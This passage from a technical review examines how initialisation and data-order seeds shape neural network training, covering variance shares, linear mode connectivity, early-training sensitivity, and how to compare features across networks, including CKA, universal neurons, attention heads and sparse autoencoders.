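| Interaction | 5.78 + 5.20 − 6.74 | 4.25 | 63% |

The researchers did most of their training runs with arithmetic that gives identical results every time. If these runs were among them, the last row contains no hardware noise and consists entirely of interaction.

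The calculation illustrates the method, but five runs per condition are far too few to establish the shares. If the losses are normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of two such variances extends from about a tenth of the measured ratio to ten times it. The true share of either initialisation or data order could therefore be anything from zero to about 90 per cent. The data are compatible with strong amplification and with a large main effect of either seed.

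More runs would narrow these ranges, but they take a lot of compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines separate measures for the two sources of variation but sets them aside because they require too much compute for large models. Instead, it measures how much a score fluctuates over the last few checkpoints, or saved copies, of a single run. This estimates how noisy a benchmark is without extra runs, but a single run cannot show which seed is responsible.

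### Image generation

*The FID Lottery* (2026) has larger samples, with 24 or 25 networks per condition. The networks generate images and are scored by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better, and the average was 34.74.

| What varied | SD of FID | Variance as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation, data order and training noise | 0.438 | 100% |
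| Training noise only | 0.336 | 59% |
| Initialisation only | 0.294 | 45% |
| Data order only | 0.221 | 25% |
| Nothing except GPU arithmetic | 0.047 | 1% |

Each source produced a substantial part of the spread here, but none produced all of it. The three variances add up to 129 per cent of the total, and the researchers conclude that the sources overlap. These figures alone are weak evidence of overlap, because a variance estimated from 25 runs can easily be off by 30 per cent.

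The same study also has a more informative crossed grid, which combines ten initialisations with 15 pairings of data order and training noise. The researchers ranked the initialisations within each pairing and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.41, equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.36 between two rankings. The initialisation with the best average came first in only 5 of the 15 pairings. When they instead ranked the pairings within each initialisation, W was between 0.11 and 0.13, hardly above the 0.10 expected from unrelated rankings.

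The initialisations therefore interacted strongly with the other sources, but they also had a main effect. A correlation of 0.36 implies that roughly a third of the variation between initialisations within a typical pairing was consistent across pairings. The initialisations' averages over the pairings ranged from 34.49 to 35.27, although the researchers describe them as nearly interchangeable once averaged this way. With no main effect, ten averages of 15 runs each would typically span about 0.35, less than half that range.

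The last row of the table also shows a limit to the 2021 result, in which GPU arithmetic alone produced nearly the full variation on CIFAR-10. In that row, reruns with identical seeds ended with weights that typically differed by 5 to 6 per cent of their overall size, yet the FID hardly changed. Two unrelated sets of weights of equal size would differ by about 140 per cent, so these reruns probably stayed fairly close to each other. Small differences evidently do not always grow until runs are as far apart as independent ones.

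### What "either source is enough" means

If changing either seed alone produces almost the full spread in scores, fixing one of them will not make training much more reproducible. A laboratory that fixes the initialisation and reshuffles the data should still expect its scores to vary about as much as when both seeds change. The result also makes it unlikely that either seed has a large main effect on the score.

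However, it does not show which seed caused a particular high score. With complete amplification, that question has no general answer, because the same initialisation would have scored differently with another data order.

The one-bit experiments also test how far selection from initial structure determines what a network learns. Two networks that begin one bit apart contain practically the same features and subnetworks at the start, but after training they classify about a tenth of the test images differently. The starting weights therefore do not fix individual predictions. They could still fix which features the network learns, since two networks can share most of their features and differ on borderline images.

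### Variation in scores and variation in features

Most of the spread in accuracy may have little to do with features. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 passes and split the test set into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. A network's errors on different images were also almost independent. For example, 36.2 per cent of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If these successes were independent, 21.97 per cent would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83 per cent.

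A network's test accuracy is therefore largely the sum of many separate chance results on difficult images. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation of accuracy would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images, compared with the 0.149 measured on the 10,000 test images.

For tasks with two categories, a simple formula predicts the spread:

variance of test accuracy ≈ average error rate / 2n

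Here n is the number of test examples. With an error rate of 2 per cent and 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.1 percentage points. The formula assumes that the networks are about equally good and that they are calibrated as a group, so that if 35 per cent of them label certain images as cats, about 35 per cent of those images are cats. Across 511 two-category versions of CIFAR-10, the formula's predictions were very accurate.

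The formula has no term for initialisation or data order. If varying either seed produces calibrated networks with the same error rate, the spreads will be similar even if the two seeds change different features. Jordan also shows that when networks are calibrated, the share of images that two of them classify differently must equal the average error rate. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Summers and Dinneen, the error rate was 10 per cent and the networks differed on 10.5 to 10.7 per cent of images, whichever source of randomness varied.

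Summers and Dinneen also compared the networks' internal activations using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. The sources of variation again had similar effects, except for some differences in the early layers. This evidence is more relevant to which features networks learn, but the method gives one number for a whole layer and does not show which features two networks share.

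An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. This helps only if the networks make different errors, so the benefit is another indirect measure of how much they differ. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, varying either seed alone gave most of the benefit, and data order helped slightly more than initialisation. Initialisation had the larger standard deviation in loss, but there were too few runs for either ranking to be reliable.

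Some differences in scores reflect real differences between networks. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large on MRPC 1,000 times, the standard deviation in accuracy was 2.24 points, and an estimated 2.08 points would remain with unlimited test data. For the smaller BERT-base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. Networks that are equally good on familiar inputs can also differ on unusual ones. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches. These experiments varied all the seeds together, so they cannot show which one was responsible.

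Equal scores can also hide an effect that comes entirely from one seed. Snapp and Shamir (2021), in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, trained pairs of tiny networks on artificial data with 32 yes-or-no inputs. In one design, all the inputs feed into a single hidden unit, which feeds the output. Some pairs with different initialisations learned weights of opposite sign, but pairs with the same initialisation never did, however thoroughly the researchers shuffled the data.

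The loss was the same in either case, because reversing the signs of the weights into and out of the hidden unit leaves the output unchanged. A crossed analysis would therefore show no effect of initialisation on the loss, but would show that initialisation determined the hidden unit's sign.

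## When in training the data order stops changing the outcome

A tiny difference at the start of training can grow until two networks differ as much as unrelated ones, but the same difference introduced later has much less effect. Researchers study this by copying a partly trained network and training the copies on the remaining data in different orders. In image classifiers larger than the simplest, the order affects which region of weights the network reaches only during roughly the first 1.5 to 20 per cent of training, but it affects individual predictions for much longer.

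### The branching experiment

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used the following procedure:

1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
2. Make two identical copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own data order.
4. Measure the error of the networks that lie on the straight line between the two final sets of weights.

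Each network on that line is a weighted average of the two copies, αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their final weights and α runs from 0 to 1. If E(W) is the error of a network with weights W, the barrier is

barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½ [E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

For example, if the copies have error rates of 8 and 10 per cent and the worst network between them has an error rate of 30 per cent, the barrier is 21 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues used the error rate for E. Other researchers use the loss and call the result the loss barrier. Two networks with no barrier between them are linearly connected, and researchers usually say they lie in the same basin, a region of low loss with no ridge across it.

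At k = 0 the copies share only their starting weights, so the procedure is a separated-seed experiment with a fixed initialisation. At larger k they also share their first k batches. The results don't strictly isolate the effect of data order, because each copy also had its own random image augmentations.

### When the copies become stable

Frankle and colleagues called a network stable at step k if the barrier between its copies was below 2 percentage points. They tested 30 positions along each line between copies and averaged over three initialisations with three runs each. The results below use error on test images.

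| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Initialisation | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small images) | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (photographs) | Pass 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Pass 18 | 20% |

For every network except LeNet, a small network trained on an easy task, copies made at initialisation were separated by a barrier so high that the networks between them did no better than guessing. The starting weights alone therefore determined the basin only for LeNet.

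The ImageNet figures depend on which images are used to measure error. When error was measured on the training images, ResNet-50 became stable after pass 18, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point tested.

Copies made later also have less training left to move apart, and that alone could make them look stable. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained every pair of copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for the full length, restarting the step-size schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so stability depended on the state of the network at step k, not on how much training remained.

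Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, found similar timing with ResNet-20. On both CIFAR-10 and the related 100-category dataset CIFAR-100, the barrier fell close to zero when the copies split after two to five passes over the data. The 2,000 steps in the table are about five passes.

### Connected networks still make different predictions

Copies in the same basin still classify some images differently. Fort and colleagues counted the test images on which two copies disagreed, and scaled the result so that 1 meant unrelated errors. This distance was still well above zero for copies that split late enough to have no barrier between them, and it kept shrinking with later splits. They kept the step size constant and trained the copies until the distances settled, so neither shrinking steps nor too little training explains the pattern.

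Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the same gradual decline in small language models that predict text one byte at a time. Their measure, the spread, is the amount by which an ensemble's loss is lower than the average loss of its members. They split the copies at four points between 0.5 and 62.5 per cent of training and compared their spread with that of models that had different initialisations and different data orders. The share of the spread lost by splitting after b of T bytes of training followed

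share lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

According to this formula, copies that split after 3 per cent of training, when ResNet-20 is already stable, keep about 82 per cent of the spread. Copies that split halfway keep 37 per cent. Copies that split with a tenth of training left would keep about 18 per cent, although that figure extrapolates beyond the last split tested. Some of the decline may arise because copies that split later had less time to diverge.

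In the same study, changing the data order as well as the initialisation increased the spread by only about 4 per cent on average. Data order still matters, because the formula implies that copies with the same initialisation have about 92 per cent of the full spread if they split after 0.5 per cent of training. Either source alone produces nearly all the disagreement, as with accuracy on CIFAR-10.

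Low barriers between branched language models are not unusual. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) found no barrier, at any size tested, between models that shared an initial stretch of training and then trained separately, some on different data mixtures.

A flat line between two copies also does not mean that further training could easily carry one to the other. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, point to the random jitter that small batches cause. In a narrow valley the jitter raises the loss more than in a wide one, so noisy training drifts towards wider places. Suppose the loss is ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the valley, x the distance from its floor and g(y) its curvature. Averaged over the jitter in x, the network moves along the valley as if it faced an extra loss of

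T ln g(y)

where T is the strength of the noise, which increases with the step size and decreases with the batch size. Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the branching experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that curvature rises in the middle of the line between two copies. This rise persists for later splits than the loss barrier does. Data order can therefore still influence where in a basin a network settles after it has stopped influencing which basin that is.

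### One small change at a chosen moment

The branching experiment gives the copies different batches at every step after the split, so it cannot show how large a disturbance a network can absorb at a single step. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) measures this by changing one copy slightly at step t, then training both copies on the same batches with deterministic arithmetic, so any final difference must come from that change.

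The experiments used two kinds of perturbation, both scaled relative to the size of the weights at initialisation. A batch perturbation moves the weights in the direction of one extra training step on new examples, as a change of data order might. A Gaussian perturbation moves them in a random direction.

With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a 0.01 per cent change to the weights at the start of training led to a large loss barrier between the altered and unaltered networks by the end. Changing one weight was enough, even though the disturbance was well below the usual noise of GPU arithmetic. Summers and Dinneen had already shown that one-bit changes alter a network's predictions. The barrier shows that the altered network also ends in a different basin.

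The sensitivity fell quickly, and the same small changes caused much lower barriers when Kwok and colleagues applied them after 0.5 per cent of training, or about 125 of 25,000 steps. Halfway through training, only a change of about 10 per cent of the initial scale still produced a barrier. The direction of the change hardly mattered early on, but later the network tolerated random changes better than changes in the direction of a training step. Tests with random noise can therefore overstate how well a network would tolerate new data.

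Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially throughout training. Multiplying the difference by a constant factor of 1 − αh per step is therefore too simple to describe a full training run.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, made a comparable change in language-model pretraining, but to the data. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, for 9,536 steps. At step 200 they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch and kept everything else identical. The final weights of the changed and unchanged runs were 44.1 per cent as far apart as those of runs with different seeds, but the barrier between them was only 3.0 per cent as high. Models that had seen the inserted passage predicted it better 50 steps later, but this advantage was no longer detectable by the end of training.

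Speck and Shepard tested only step 200, about 2 per cent of the way through training, so they cannot say whether the same replacement at step 1 would have sent the model to a different basin. Replacing one sequence also disturbs training far less than reshuffling all the remaining data. Their result shows that the distance between weights is a poor substitute for measuring the barrier, since two networks can be far apart and have almost no barrier between them.

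### Warm-up, width and the optimiser

Kwok and colleagues also changed the training settings. Most training programs begin with a warm-up, in which the step size rises gradually from near zero. Extending it from 2 to 20 per cent of training made the network less sensitive to early changes. A wider network with 8 layers instead of 20, and a similar number of weights, was even more stable. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam made training less stable. Combining the wide network with the long warm-up was more stable than using either alone, but changes at initialisation still produced barriers.

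The effects of two other settings, batch size and weight decay, are unclear. The main text of *The Butterfly Effect* reports that larger batches increase stability and that weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, reduces it, but an appendix reports the opposite for both. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues repeat the main text's version on their conference poster, without new data that would settle the matter.

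The point in training when data order stops changing the outcome depends on the network, the task and the training settings, so the figure of 3 per cent of training found for one ResNet on CIFAR-10 can't be used to predict that point for a language model with a different optimiser.

### Networks that start from pretraining

Fine-tuning was stable from the first step for small image models, as one might expect of pretrained networks, which have already passed through the sensitive early phase. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, fine-tuned copies of it on CIFAR-10 and changed one copy at the first step of fine-tuning. From late pretraining checkpoints, changes of up to 1 per cent of the initial scale produced loss barriers of 0.00.

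The copies' weights still moved apart, ending 39.4 units from each other after a change of 0.001 per cent and 40.4 units after a change a thousand times larger. Small differences evidently still grow after pretraining, but they no longer lead to a different basin.

By contrast, more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned two of the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models pretrained with different seeds, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, QNLI and RTE, the barriers were highest for the checkpoint with the most pretraining. OLMo, a model with a billion weights, also became less stable with more pretraining when fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

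These results conflict with a prediction in the forum post *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*. The post noted that fine-tuned copies of BERT are often disconnected, whereas those of RoBERTa, which was pretrained for much longer on more data, are connected. It inferred that longer pretraining makes the result of fine-tuning depend less on the seeds. But BERT and RoBERTa differ in more than the length of pretraining. Kwok and colleagues' comparison of checkpoints from the same pretraining run is a cleaner test, although they averaged only two runs per setting.

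Kwok and colleagues suggest that the most heavily trained checkpoints had overfitted their pretraining data and become brittle. Their accuracy figures, which cover one of the two MultiBERTs, offer little support for this, because after fine-tuning, that model's final checkpoint had the best accuracy on all five tasks. Whatever the cause, runs that start from the same pretrained weights do not always end in the same basin, so data order could still have sent runs in the BERT grids to different basins even though their starting weights were almost identical.

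### Four phases in Pythia models

Instead of branching one run, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed separate runs and measured how similar their predictions were at each checkpoint. They used five of the ten Pythia seeds at each of the five sizes in the PolyPythias suite. For every position in a sample of text, they compared the probabilities p and q that two models gave to each possible next token s, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

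KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

This measure is zero if the predictions are identical and is larger the more they differ. Its average over pairs of models and positions in the text went through four phases.

| Phase | Approximate steps | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Each token according to how common it is, whatever the context |
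| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that depend on context, in ways that differ between seeds |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | Increasingly similar tokens, especially in larger models |

The loss fell steadily throughout, so during the third phase the models became better predictors while growing less alike. The smallest models never recovered their similarity and ended about as different from one another as they had begun. These results are averages, and individual words differed widely. Models came to agree closely on common words and on function words such as "the", but by the end they disagreed more about rare words than they had before training.

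Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern on a grammar test. The MultiBERTs also diverged and then slowly reconverged, but their public checkpoints skip from step 0 to step 20,000, so they miss the first two phases. Warm-up may complicate these results because the step size was still changing when the models were changing fastest.

These experiments show when the runs diverge, but not whether the initialisation or the data order is responsible, because the suite's standard seeds change both, as *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes.

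A difference between runs may also appear later in training than its cause. Two models that both predict tokens by their overall frequency behave alike, even if their weights already determine that they will later use context differently. A branching experiment could test this by copying one Pythia model at step 256 and training the copies on different data orders. If the copies diverged as much as separate runs do, differences in the batches after step 256 would be enough to produce that divergence. If the copies stayed close, the divergence between separate runs would come from their starting weights or first 256 batches.

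### The state after k steps

If the data order after step k does not change which basin the network ends in, the network's state at step k must determine the basin. That state depends on both the starting weights and the first k batches. Copies made at k = 0 share their starting weights but usually end in different basins, so the early batches matter too.

High sensitivity early in training could explain the large interactions between the two seeds in crossed experiments. If an outcome depends on the network's state at an early step k, and training before k is highly sensitive, then each pairing of initialisation and early data order produces a different state. Neither seed alone would predict the outcome, even though the outcome would be largely settled by step k.

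It also weakens the case that training selects from structure present at initialisation. Training may well select from what is in the network at step k, but by then that includes things the network has learned. Fort and colleagues tested how much this learning matters by training a network normally for a while and then replacing it with a linear approximation. The approximation can recombine the ways in which the network's output already responds to changes in its weights, but it cannot develop new ones. When they switched after three or four passes over the data, the final error was no more than a third of what it was when they switched at initialisation. When they switched after 15 to 45 per cent of training, the approximation performed about as well as a fully trained network.

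Much of what the network needed was therefore not available to this kind of recombination at the start, and developed largely before it was settled which basin training would reach. The random weights could still contain useful structure that a linear approximation cannot exploit. Research on lottery tickets, which are small trainable subnetworks, looks for such structure.

Barriers also don't show that the starting weights are unimportant. Two networks in different basins might have learned the same features but assigned them to different units. Kwok and colleagues tried to undo this rearrangement by pairing up similar units, but the barriers did not fall. This suggests that the networks differed by more than the order of their units, though the method may have missed a better pairing.

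A more direct test would cross three factors (the initialisation, the order of the first k batches and the order of the rest) and compare the features each network learned. If the starting weights determine the features, networks with the same initialisation should learn the same ones regardless of the order of the early batches. If the state at step k determines them, the features should vary with the order of the early batches and change little with the order of the later ones.

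## Deciding whether two networks learned the same feature

Most crossed experiments compare accuracy, which is measured for each network separately. Testing whether the starting weights determine the features requires a score that compares two networks, and such scores are easy to misread. Two networks can learn the same features in different units and look unrelated. Networks that shared starting weights can also look more alike than they are, because they inherited the same layout.

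### Comparing pairs of networks

Two networks can share both seeds, only the initialisation, only the data order, or neither. In this invented example, the score is the average share of one network's features that the other network also has:

| | Same data order | Different data order |
|---|---|---|
| Same initialisation | 90% | 60% |
| Different initialisation | 45% | 40% |

Networks that share both seeds differ only by the noise floor, so on average no other group should score above 90 per cent. Networks that share neither seed still have 40 per cent of their features in common, because they have the same architecture and learn from the same data. Sharing only the initialisation adds 20 points to this baseline, and sharing only the order adds 5. If these effects simply added up, sharing both would give 65 per cent. The other 25 points are the interaction:

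s(both) − s(initialisation) − s(order) + s(neither) = 90 − 60 − 45 + 40 = 25

The variance model for single scores gives the covariance between two networks' scores. Suppose a network scores 1 if it has a certain feature and 0 if it does not. Two networks that share only an initialisation have only the effect aᵢ in common, so the covariance between their scores is σ²(a). The covariance is σ²(b) if they share only a data order, and σ²(a) + σ²(b) + σ²(ab) if they share both.

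If training selects features from the initial network, both scores in the top row should be close to 90 per cent and both in the bottom row close to 40. If training completely amplifies small differences, every score except the top left should be close to 40.

A grid of five initialisations and five data orders contains 25 networks and 300 pairs, of which 50 share an initialisation, 50 share an order and 200 share neither. To get pairs that share both, networks must be retrained with the same two seeds. Each network belongs to 24 of the 300 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. Any conclusion about initialisations is still based on only five of them.

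### Why identical networks can look unrelated

Consider a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b)

W₁ and b determine what each hidden unit responds to, σ acts on each unit separately, and W₂ combines the results. Reordering the units with a permutation matrix P, and the columns of W₂ to match, gives

(W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x + Pb) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x + b) = f(x)

Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. This is called permutation symmetry, and a layer of 512 units has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orderings. Suppose unit 1 responds to wheels and unit 2 to windows, and a reordered copy of the network swaps them. Index-matched similarity compares unit 1 with unit 1, which pairs a wheel detector with a window detector, so the score can be low even though the two networks compute the same function.

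The initialisation determines the order of a network's units. If an experimenter reorders the units of a randomly initialised network and trains it on the same batches, every training step performs the same calculation on reordered numbers. The result is a reordered copy of the original trained network, apart from rounding differences. Networks with different initialisations therefore look unrelated when their units are matched by index, even if they learn exactly the same features.

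Language models have a further symmetry. Their layers pass information through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) shows that, in a common type of transformer, one can rotate this list and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the output. A feature's direction in the residual stream therefore has meaning only within its own network.

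Since these rotations leave the loss unchanged, the gradient never pushes the weights along them. Zhang and Goldstein argue that the coordinates should therefore stay close to where the initialisation put them. The argument is exact only under idealised conditions and does not fully cover Adam, which scales the update to each weight separately. In practice, Zhang and Goldstein could still recognise the original coordinates in models that had trained on trillions of further tokens.

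### Shared coordinates and shared content

Zhang and Goldstein also trained four language models with 291 million weights each, combining two initialisation seeds with two datasets, one of general web text and one of mathematical text. Changing the dataset therefore changed the content of the training data as well as its order. The researchers then compared the models' embedding matrices, which hold one row of numbers for each token.

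For two embedding matrices E and E′, the method finds the rotation (or reflection) that best maps one onto the other. It then measures how close that rotation is to a simple reordering of the coordinates. If c is the measure of closeness and n the number of coordinates, the probability of a match this good between unrelated networks is at most about

n! · exp(−c²/2)

The factor n! accounts for the search over all possible orderings. Models with the same seed matched clearly despite training on different datasets, while models with different seeds did not match significantly even when they had trained on the same dataset.

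The test measures whether the coordinates line up, not how well the embeddings fit each other after rotation. Two models could arrange all their tokens identically and still fail it if an arbitrary rotation separated them. The result therefore does not show that initialisation, rather than data, determines what a model learns. Models that shared only a dataset showed similar block patterns in their attention matrices, which Zhang and Goldstein interpret as a sign of similar attention features.

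Another of their experiments shows that a pretrained network can keep its coordinates through retraining. They replaced the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 coordinates, with zeros and retrained the whole model with a different tokenizer. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5, just below the formula's significance threshold of about 102. After 4.8 billion, all 896 coordinates lined up with those of the original model. Since the new embeddings started at zero, they must have taken their coordinates from the rest of the network.

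*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports another trace of the starting weights: each seed gives an untrained language model its own token preferences, which remain detectable throughout training. This trace is useful for identifying a model's origin, but it may play no part in how the model performs its task. Similarly, when traits pass between models with shared starting weights, this doesn't show that the models learned the same features, since they may only have coordinates in common.

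### Four ways to measure similarity

Permutation-matched similarity solves the ordering problem by pairing units one-to-one across the two networks so that their total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. The search also picks up chance resemblances, so even unrelated networks score above zero.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids pairing units at all. If X and Y contain the activations of two layers on the same inputs, with each unit's average subtracted, its simplest version is

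CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Reordering or rotating the units does not change the result. Dictionary matching first breaks each network's activations down into separate features, then looks for counterparts between the two lists.

These methods can give opposite answers. Imagine a layer with eleven unrelated features, one per unit. One has a variance of 10 and the others have a variance of 1. The table compares this layer with three others:

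| Second layer | Index matching | Permutation matching | CKA | Ideal dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same features, every unit moved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 of 11 |
| Same features, mixed across units | Depends on the mixture | Below 1 | 1 | 11 of 11 |
| Only the strongest feature the same | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1 of 11 |

In the last row, CKA is high because it weights each feature by the square of its variance. The shared feature contributes 10² = 100 and the ten others contribute 1 each, so CKA is 100/110, or about 0.91. If the layers instead shared only the ten weaker features, CKA would be 0.09. *What shapes feature representations* (2020) reports the same problem in trained networks with a related measure, where one easy feature can dominate the score even when the network also represents another.

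The choice of measure has affected conclusions about whether networks learn the same features. *Convergent Learning* (2015) matched individual units and found a core of shared features, plus some rare ones that only one network had learned. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) compared the spaces spanned by groups of units and found convolutional layers less similar than researchers had expected. It left open whether the networks really differed or the measure was unsuitable.

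A year later, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) showed that CKA could identify corresponding layers in networks with different initialisations where earlier measures failed. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) found the same with five image classifiers, where every layer of one network was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. This shows that corresponding layers are broadly similar, but they can still differ in many of their weaker features.

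### Neurons that recur across GPT-2 models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They recorded how strongly each neuron responded to 100 million tokens of text and calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons from different models. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal, meaning they had counterparts in other models that consistently responded to the same inputs. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation.

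Comparing responses to the same text avoids the problem of differing coordinates. However, it counts a feature as shared only if a single neuron represents it in both models. This misses any feature that one model spreads over several neurons, so the models may share much more than 5 per cent of their features.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal neurons appear early in training and become more common, especially in deeper layers. More than 80 per cent of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Switching them off raised the loss significantly, so the models rely on them.

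These may be joint-seed runs, because models described as having different random seeds may or may not have seen the data in the same order.

### Attention heads

In a language model, attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each. The weights for all tokens form an attention pattern, whose rows and columns stand for tokens and so mean the same thing in every network.

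Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention patterns in 26 designs of small language model. They trained 50 networks for each design with two, four or eight layers, and five for each of the two twelve-layer designs. For each head in one network, they found the head in the same layer of another network with the most similar attention pattern, averaged over 100 prompts. They defined a head's stability as the average of these highest similarities across all the other networks.

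Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer design, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was larger in deeper networks. In later layers, unstable heads tended to matter more to the network's predictions, although the correlations were small and noisy.

Some of the dip may come from the measure. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble others in their own layer, whereas heads in the middle layers are more distinctive. A head is more likely to have a close match if all the candidates are similar, even if the two networks divide functions among their heads differently.

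The measure also has a high baseline. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated patterns have positive similarity. The first token can only attend to itself, so the first row is identical for every head. This matters most for short prompts and could partly explain why stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

Changing the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which adds weight decay, made heads more stable in the deeper models and barely affected performance. The evidence is stronger for eight layers than for twelve, because the twelve-layer AdamW models also used twice the step size.

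The residual stream was more stable than the heads, but the researchers measured it with CKA and the heads with attention similarity. These measures are on different scales, so a CKA score of 0.9 can't be compared directly with an average attention similarity of 0.7. CKA can also be high when networks share only their strongest features.

The networks had different initialisations and the same training data, but it is unclear whether they were trained on it in the same order. The published settings include a seed for the model but no seed for the data.

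### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that breaks a model's activations down into separate features. It converts an activation vector x into a long list z in which most entries are zero, then uses that list to reconstruct the original:

z = TopK(Ex + e), x̂ = Dz + d

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each position in the list is a latent, and the corresponding column of D is its direction in the model's activations. The full set of directions is called a dictionary.

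Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the SAE's initialisation. They matched latents between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings chose the same pair and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

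Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, shared only 42 per cent of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were still easy to interpret, so a clear interpretation does not guarantee that a feature will reappear in another SAE. One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description could predict when the latent would be active with 86.5 per cent accuracy, yet the latent's similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

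Overlap depends heavily on dictionary size. When Paulo and Belrose changed only the number of latents, larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, retrained an SAE with just 15 latents under five seeds and found counterparts for 93.3 per cent of them on average. That SAE used activations averaged over whole sentences from a different model, so its size may not be the only reason for the high figure.

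Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) suggest in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that small dictionaries recover the most common features and larger ones add progressively rarer features. In their experiments on text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the features in a dictionary with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 latents. Under their theory, two large dictionaries need not agree on every rare feature.

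The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists initialisation and data order among the causes of instability in sparse autoencoders. However, the study it cites for differences between seeds, by Paulo and Belrose, used the same data order in every run, so its result is evidence only about initialisation.

### What happens to the unmatched features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one layer of GPT-2. They kept the data order fixed, so only the initialisation varied. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar direction. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at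 most 5 per cent.

The average is higher than the 42 per cent for Pythia, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a dictionary half the size and compared only decoder directions. Allowing several latents to match the same counterpart is unlikely to explain the difference, because both studies found that one-to-one matching gave almost the same result.

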